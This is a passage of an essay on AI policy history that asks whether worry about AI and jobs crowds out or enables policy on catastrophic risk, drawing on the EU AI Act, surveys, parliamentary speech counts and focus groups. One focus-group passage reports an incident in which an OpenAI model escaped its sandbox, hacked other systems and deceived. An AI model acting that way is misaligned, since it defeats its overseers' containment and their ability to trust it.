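The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021 as a product-safety law. It sorts uses of AI by how much harm they could do, with stricter rules for the riskier ones. That structure suits a system with a single purpose, such as software that reads X-rays, but it fits a general-purpose model badly because the developer doesn't know whether a customer will use the model to write poems or to screen job applicants.

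According to Kraus, France proposed extending the Act to general-purpose models around the spring of 2022, about six months before ChatGPT was released. The idea of regulating these models in Europe therefore came before the shock of 2023, though the shock may well have affected how strict the rules became.

In late 2023 France reversed its position and, with Germany and Italy, opposed binding rules for general-purpose models. Their joint paper argued for voluntary self-regulation so that European companies could compete in the "global race of AI". Kraus connects France's change to Mistral, a French AI company that had raised €105 million that June. Cédric O, a Mistral co-founder and former French minister for digital affairs, warned that the costs of complying could "kill Mistral". Negotiators still kept the rules in the December 2023 deal.

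The most serious threat to Europe's rules on advanced AI came from governments that wanted an AI industry. As in the United States and Britain, enthusiasm for growth seems to have hindered policy on catastrophic risk more than anxiety about jobs did.

The AI Act classes systems that employers use to recruit or manage workers as high-risk, so developers must meet extra requirements before selling them. These rules protect people from unfair treatment by software and do not address how many jobs AI destroys. The rules for general-purpose models come from a different tradition, and no part of them has an obvious source in employment policy. As Pralle and colleagues point out, the Act defines systemic risk by its impact on the EU market and by harm that can spread through the value chain, meaning the companies and customers that build on a model. The Act describes catastrophe in these terms because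 it is a law about trade in products.

An older policy on product safety did help here, because a bill was already in progress. The Act gives the Commission binding powers over developers of general-purpose models, which neither the British nor the American institute has. Product-safety offices also already had an enforcement system. The Bundesnetzagentur (2026) explains that existing German authorities will keep supervising AI in the sectors they already regulate, such as finance, while the agency coordinates them and supervises products that previously had no regulator.

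### Comparing the bodies by origin

| Body or law | Original purpose | Later part in policy on catastrophic risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| German AI Observatory | Work | None evident |
| OECD programme on AI and work | Work | Indirect, through its scales of AI capability |
| Global Partnership's future-of-work group | Work | None evident |
| OECD digital-policy staff | Growth and trustworthy technology | Work on AI incidents, AI futures and G7 reporting |
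| EU expert group | Ethics | Drafted a warning about general AI, then cut most of it |
| EU AI Act | Product safety | Binding rules for general-purpose models |
| BSI | Cybersecurity | Security side of the German institute |
| Bundesnetzagentur | Regulating networks | Safety side of the German institute |

The bodies that took on frontier AI already dealt with technical systems or with the companies that sell them, so their staff had some idea of how to test a product, investigate a failure or get information out of a firm. The labour bodies knew about employers and unions, whose views weren't needed to find out whether a model could copy itself. The EU's ethicists were an intermediate case, because they noticed the possibility of catastrophic risk early but disagreed about whether it was real and had no power to act on it.

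The table shows what governments asked each body to do, which may differ from what it could have done. Nobody appears to have asked the German observatory to look at loss of control. Its data scientists and their colleagues in strategic foresight might have done it competently, and a minister who wanted a small monitoring team in 2021 could reasonably have started with them.

There are also too few cases to support a general rule. Only three of the bodies were created to study work, and the same German ministry ran one and financed another, so they are closer to two independent cases than three. Because Germany also belongs to the OECD, the G7 and the EU, a single decision in Berlin could affect several rows of the table. Nobody can estimate from so few cases how often a jobs office helps with later policy on catastrophic risk, or say whether Germany would have founded its institute sooner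 without an observatory.

France had joined the international network of safety institutes by the autumn of 2024, well before Germany founded its own institute. The two countries share the same EU law and belong to the same international organisations, but France was also preparing to host a world summit on AI and had Mistral's interests to consider, so its earlier start can't be attributed to the lack of a German-style observatory.

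## Whether concern about jobs displaces concern about catastrophe

The delay argument assumes that concern about jobs reduces concern about catastrophe, while the enabling argument is stronger if the two grow together. Researchers have used survey experiments, emails to legislators and counts of speeches to study how concerns about AI affect one another. Nobody seems to have run the ideal experiment, which would raise concern about jobs in a randomly chosen group of officials and then measure their concern about catastrophe. The evidence therefore comes from studies that resemble it in some respects.

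### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the complaint that warnings about extinction draw attention away from harms AI is already causing. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 9,300 of them American and the rest British. Some participants read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. To keep the tone constant, they had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*.

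Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. They judged whether AI was capable of causing each outcome, how likely it was within ten years, and how large its impact would be. The headlines about extinction had the expected effect on fear of extinction, raising AI's rated capability to cause it by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Their effect on ratings of immediate risks was less consistent:

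| Study | Rating of immediate risks | Scale | Change after extinction headlines | Adjusted p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Capability | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| 2 | Impact | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| 2 | Likelihood | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| 3 | Capability | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| 3 | Capability | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| 3 | Impact | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| 3 | Likelihood | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

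(A p-value is the probability of seeing a change at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted theirs because they were testing many hypotheses at once.)

Six of the seven changes are increases, including the only one that is clearly not due to chance. The exception, a fall in rated impact in Study 2, is what crowding out would look like, but it just missed the usual significance threshold of 0.05 and did not reappear in Study 3, which had 4,800 participants.

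This is good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people stop worrying about job losses, bias or misinformation. The delay argument depends on the opposite effect, that concern about jobs reduces concern about catastrophe. The results count against the simple idea that people have a fixed amount of worry about AI, since raising either concern would then lower the other. But the two concerns did not start out equal. Participants thought AI was much more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and much more likely to. A strong, familiar worry might be harder to displace than a weaker one, so concern about jobs could still displace concern about catastrophe even though the reverse does not happen.

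The same data may allow a direct test. One group read only headlines about immediate harms. A chart in the article includes that group's ratings of existential risks, but the text contains no estimate of the headlines' effect on them. Hoes and Gilardi have put the data in a public archive, so another researcher could calculate the effect without a new experiment. The test would still be imperfect, because immediate harms include much besides jobs.

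Using ratings at all is also a problem, because a participant can give every risk nine out of ten, while a minister with one spare analyst has to choose what the analyst works on. Crowding out in government is mostly competition for staff time, so ministries could show a lot of displacement even if public opinion showed none.

The essay *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* draws a broader conclusion from the experiments. It grants that one worry about AI sometimes distracts from another, but recommends assuming that any particular claim of distraction is false. It also points out that Hoes called the existential threat "sci-fi doom" when announcing the paper, so any bias probably ran against her result, which makes the finding more believable. But one study of the public, which tested for distraction in only one direction, is not enough to support the general rule.

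### Starting with jobs

Testing whether concern about jobs affects concern about catastrophe requires making people more worried about jobs, which has proved difficult. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes a March 2024 experiment in which Anil Menon and a colleague, Zhang, told three groups that job-threatening AI would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060, and gave a fourth group no date. The group told 2026 was not significantly more worried than the group told 2060. Menon called Americans' beliefs about automation "stubborn".

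One reason may be that most readers already worry about AI's effect on jobs, so a short text on the subject can't add much to that worry. Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy and found that they knew little about AI and automation but were widely pessimistic about the effects on the labour market.

Campaigners have been more interested in which worry gets people to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. There were three messages each on jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, each asking which of four messages was most compelling and which was least. On average, messages about jobs did best and messages about existential risk did worst.

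This ranking is weak evidence that concern about jobs displaces concern about catastrophe, because respondents had to pick the most compelling of four messages and may have found the others persuasive too. In the polls that Trippenbach and colleagues cite, about 60 per cent of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI, and 57 per cent were concerned about jobs in a survey that one of the campaign groups ran in five countries in June 2025. The questions differed, so the two figures are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that the public holds both worries at once and finds one of them easier to act on.

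Trippenbach and colleagues, who work for campaign and policy organisations, make something close to the enabling argument about the future. They argue that if campaigns about jobs and children move AI up the list of public concerns, politicians will face more demand for structural measures against AI risk in general. They did not measure whether this happens, and their own focus groups give reason to doubt it. Participants cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected their own prospects to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Voters who think that way may not demand any policy on AI, including policy on testing models.

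The closest thing to a test of raising jobs first and catastrophe second comes from focus groups. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of sessions in July and August 2026, in which conservative and liberal men and women turned a dial to show how they felt about a script as they heard it. The script began with current problems, including jobs, data centres and harm to children, then moved on to catastrophic risks and proposed regulations. Engagious expected that discussing familiar problems first would make the script credible enough for listeners to believe the later warnings.

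In the first round, the script supported its warnings about catastrophic risk by citing Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced the executives with a real event, the "Hugging Face" incident, in which an OpenAI model had escaped its sandbox (the closed environment meant to contain it), hacked others and engaged in deception. Most participants had never heard of it, and many were horrified. They no longer treated the catastrophic risks as scaremongering.

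The groups were small, and Engagious did not assign people to scripts at random. It also changed other parts of the script between rounds, for example by admitting that the risks sounded like Hollywood. Jobs were presented together with other current problems, so nobody can isolate their effect. With those reservations, the sessions give little support to either strong view. Hearing about jobs first didn't stop people from taking catastrophe seriously a few minutes later, but the sceptics were persuaded by an incident rather than by hearing about jobs.

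### Legislators and local officials before ChatGPT

Most of this research was done after ChatGPT's release and is about the public, but two studies of American officials began earlier. In late 2021, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email about 7,300 state legislators (*In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*, 2024). They sent each legislator one of six versions at random, then recorded who clicked on the links and who registered for or attended a webinar that December.

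Some emails to legislators told a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error, and others offered expert information. A control group got only a description of the think tank. *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting*, the journal article on the experiment, reports that expert information raised engagement by 28 per cent and stories by 34 per cent. Some emails dealt with economic and geopolitical competition and others with social and ethical effects, and legislators of both parties engaged equally with the two subjects.

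Responding took time, so the emails were a real test of what busy politicians would engage with. The ethical emails did as well as the economic ones. This counts against the delay argument, because the ethical emails should have done worse if years of hearing about AI as an economic issue had closed legislators' minds to everything else. Legislators in states that had not yet passed any AI laws were more likely to engage with either kind of email, which suggests that newcomers to the subject were curious about it generally.

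None of the emails was about catastrophe, however, and the economic ones emphasised competition rather than unemployment. Each legislator also received only one kind of message, so the experiment can't show whether interest in one subject reduced the time they gave to another. A legislator might open an email about a wrongful arrest but delete one about machines escaping human control because they doubt the risk, not because they lack time.

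*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports two surveys of elected officials in American counties, towns and townships. The first covered 524 people in 2022, about six months before ChatGPT's release, and the second covered a different sample of 504 in 2023, about six months after it. Across the two surveys, 76 per cent thought that retraining people at risk of losing their jobs to automation would benefit the country, and 72 per cent thought the same of rules to ensure that AI systems are safe, robust and fair.

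With majorities that large, many officials must have favoured both policies. Each official saw only five of the fifteen policies, but if those who answered about retraining resembled those who answered about safety, at least 48 per cent would have supported both. Republicans were less keen than Democrats on both retraining and safety rules, by similar amounts. If supporting one policy had made officials less likely to support the other, one might have expected the parties to favour different ones.

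Approving of a policy in a survey doesn't commit an official to anything, and "safe, robust, and fair" describes ordinary reliability much better than it describes control of a superhuman system. These officials also had little part in the decisions that mattered. Most thought their local governments were unlikely to face choices about AI in the next few years, and 54 per cent did not feel well enough informed to make them.

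Support for regulating AI rose between the two surveys, mostly because more Republicans favored it. Expectations of what AI would do, including to jobs, did not change significantly. This is relevant to the view that ChatGPT determined the timing of policy, because its release seems to have affected what these officials wanted government to do more than how dangerous they thought AI was.

### Speeches, strategies and newspapers

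Parliamentary time is limited, so politicians must choose which concerns to raise, whereas survey respondents can express all of them. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026) examined 1,514,950 speeches from 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. A multilingual keyword search found 19,411 that might be about AI, and a language model classified 5,317 of those, or about 0.35 per cent of all speeches, as connecting AI to work. A human coder checked 538 of the model's decisions and agreed with nearly 98 per cent. Agreement was 86 per cent on a second set chosen to be difficult.

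Their figures allow a rough test of crowding out. In 2023, 1.06 per cent of all speeches were about AI, and 18 per cent of those were about work. By early 2026 the shares had risen to 1.70 per cent and 33.8 per cent. The share of all speeches that were about AI and work therefore tripled, from 0.19 to 0.57 per cent. If these speeches had displaced other speeches about AI, the share of those others should have fallen. Instead it grew from about 0.87 to 1.13 per cent, as members of parliament talked less about subjects other than AI.

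This arithmetic has two weaknesses. Keyword searches pick up some speeches that only mention AI in passing, and Chueri and Törnberg did not count speeches about catastrophic risk separately. The remainder might consist mostly of speeches about deepfakes and defence, and the share about loss of control might have shrunk. But the figures show that AI's share of parliamentary attention was not fixed, although people who make the delay argument often assume it was.

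When politicians connected AI to work in these speeches, 55.2 per cent of the responses they proposed were about enabling and investing in AI. Regulation and restriction accounted for 21.8 per cent and training for 20.6 per cent. Compensation, which includes unemployment insurance, shorter working hours and basic income, made up only 2.3 per cent. *Looking through a policy window* found that American federal agencies had much the same priorities before 2021.

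Politicians who did see AI as a threat to workers leaned strongly towards regulation and restriction in their speeches, which could mean a say for workers in how employers use AI, limits on surveillance, or an outright moratorium. About nine in ten radical-left speeches with a clear view described a threat, while conservatives, liberals, Christian Democrats and the radical right mentioned opportunities in at least 80 per cent of theirs. Worry about jobs therefore went together with a willingness to restrain the technology, as we would expect if the enabling argument were right. But the politicians who worried were mostly out of power, and governing parties were more likely than opposition parties to favour adoption, even after allowing for ideology.

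Those restraints only partly overlap with policy on catastrophic risk. A moratorium on new systems might help by giving evaluators more time to find out whether a model deceives its operators, but a limit on monitoring warehouse staff won't help with that.

African governments are an interesting comparison because many are still writing their first AI policies. Iluobe and Selvan read the strategies of thirteen countries and the African Union, along with 35 speeches and other statements from 2023 to 2026. When governments discussed risks, they focused on disinformation, privacy, bias, cybersecurity and labour market disruption. They said little about increasingly capable frontier systems or the concentration of power.

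Some governments seem to think about what could go wrong with AI, including job losses, while others mostly don't, so concern about jobs doesn't appear to displace concern about other dangers. Kenya's strategy names labour displacement as a challenge alongside "data colonialism" and the power of technology platforms, and Iluobe and Selvan rate its attention to safety as medium to high. Senegal's and Zambia's strategies focus on growth and score low on safety. The comparison is partly circular, since labour disruption counts towards the safety rating.

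Enthusiasm for growth doesn't fully explain the differences either. All the strategies strongly emphasize development, including those of Nigeria and Morocco, which also score high on safety. Morocco has gone further than any other African country in stressing the risks of advanced AI. Iluobe and Selvan coded the strategies by hand. A strategy may promise much more than a government does, so their ratings describe what governments say in public and not how they use their staff.

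*Setting the AI Agenda* searched the opinion pages of leading Swedish newspapers from 2000 to October 2023 and found 74 articles that were really about AI. Five were mainly about the labour market. Eleven argued about long-term risks, including threats to humanity's existence, and 31 about risks closer to the present. Articles about both kinds of risk became more common after ChatGPT came out, but those about short-term risks increased more.

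Politicians wrote 14 of the 74 articles. Most of those identified no risk of any kind, and none made a case about long-term risk. Only five articles in more than two decades were about unemployment, too few to have distracted politicians from long-term risk, and some of those were optimistic. One, from December 2022, described AI as changing the labour market and urged Sweden to invest so that it would not fall behind. Academics wrote most of the eleven articles that warned of long-term risk. One mathematician wrote four of them, so a single author can change the trend in a sample this small.

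### Jobs and safety on the same agenda

Concern about jobs and concern about catastrophe compete most clearly when time or money is fixed. The Bletchley summit lasted two days, and sessions on frontier AI left less time to discuss work. Kuszynski's complaint in ConservativeHome was reasonable on that point. Kuszynski cited a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI could put 300 million full-time jobs in Europe and the United States at risk, and research suggesting that it would make the remaining jobs worse. But Kuszynski also expected new jobs to replace many of the lost ones, as they had when cars replaced carriages, and so was not predicting mass unemployment.

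The complaint was less accurate as a forecast. If the Bletchley summit had made catastrophe the main subject of AI policy at the expense of jobs, parliaments should have talked less about AI and work afterwards. Chueri and Törnberg's figures show them talking about it three times as much by 2026, so the summit may have displaced jobs only from its own two-day agenda.

American legislators have since combined the two concerns. In October 2025 Senator Bernie Sanders published a report warning that AI and automation could eliminate nearly 100 million American jobs within ten years, according to Chueri and Törnberg. A few months later he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to stop construction of new AI data centres. Unlike retraining, the moratorium would slow the development of frontier models, whatever legislators' reasons for voting for it.

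The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act goes further in joining the two subjects. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced it in September 2025. It would have the Department of Energy test advanced AI systems, and the incidents it covers include both loss of control and serious damage to labour markets. The FUTURE of AI Act of 2017, by comparison, left out safety and control. In November 2025, Hawley and Senator Mark Warner introduced a separate bill that would make companies report layoffs caused by AI.

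At least one prominent senator has led on both jobs and AI safety, which would be surprising if interest in one tended to displace interest in the other. His record is weaker evidence that concern about jobs led him to AI safety, because by 2025 both subjects were familiar and a politician critical of technology companies had reason to take up either.

Voters may not need to share the same reasons for supporting an AI policy. In Engagious' first round, participants supported all six policies in the script whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Those policies included having the Department of Energy test AI systems, making companies report dangerous incidents, and requiring a "kill switch" for use in a crisis. This is the kind of agreement that Stix and Maas hoped for. It also makes it less important which worry people had first, as long as the policy addresses more than one.

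### How far this evidence reaches back to 2016

Hoes and Gilardi ran their first experiment after governments had held a summit on catastrophic risk and newspapers had spent a year covering warnings of extinction. Their participants mostly had an opinion already, and the headlines shifted it slightly. An official in 2016 would usually have had no opinion about losing control of AI. The delay argument is that attention to jobs kept officials from considering that risk at all, and a study of how existing worries change can't rule this out.

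The two studies that began before ChatGPT are therefore more useful than their subjects suggest. State legislators in 2021 had not settled on a purely economic view of AI, and those with the least experience with AI were the most receptive. Officials in 2016 had even less experience and might have been just as open to a well-presented briefing on control, although people new to a subject may also be more inclined to keep the first account they hear. In Washington, that first account included safety as well as jobs.

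The Engagious sessions suggest that the obstacle was disbelief in catastrophe rather than concern about jobs. Conservative participants in 2026 had used chatbots and heard the heads of AI companies warn of catastrophe, but they still needed a real incident to convince them. Officials in 2016 had much less exposure to the technology and no such incident to consider, and computer scientists were saying that the danger was decades away. Those officials would probably have found catastrophe implausible whether or not they had read a report on automation. This is an inference from a few focus groups, but it fits the reasons that officials gave at the time.

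A better experiment would copy Schiff and Schiff's design. Researchers could send a random half of a country's legislators a briefing on AI and jobs, wait a month, and then invite all of them to a session on loss of control. Lower attendance among the briefed half would be evidence of crowding out among politicians with limited time, while higher attendance would support the enabling argument. The experiment would work best where legislators have heard little about either subject, though such places are becoming harder to find.
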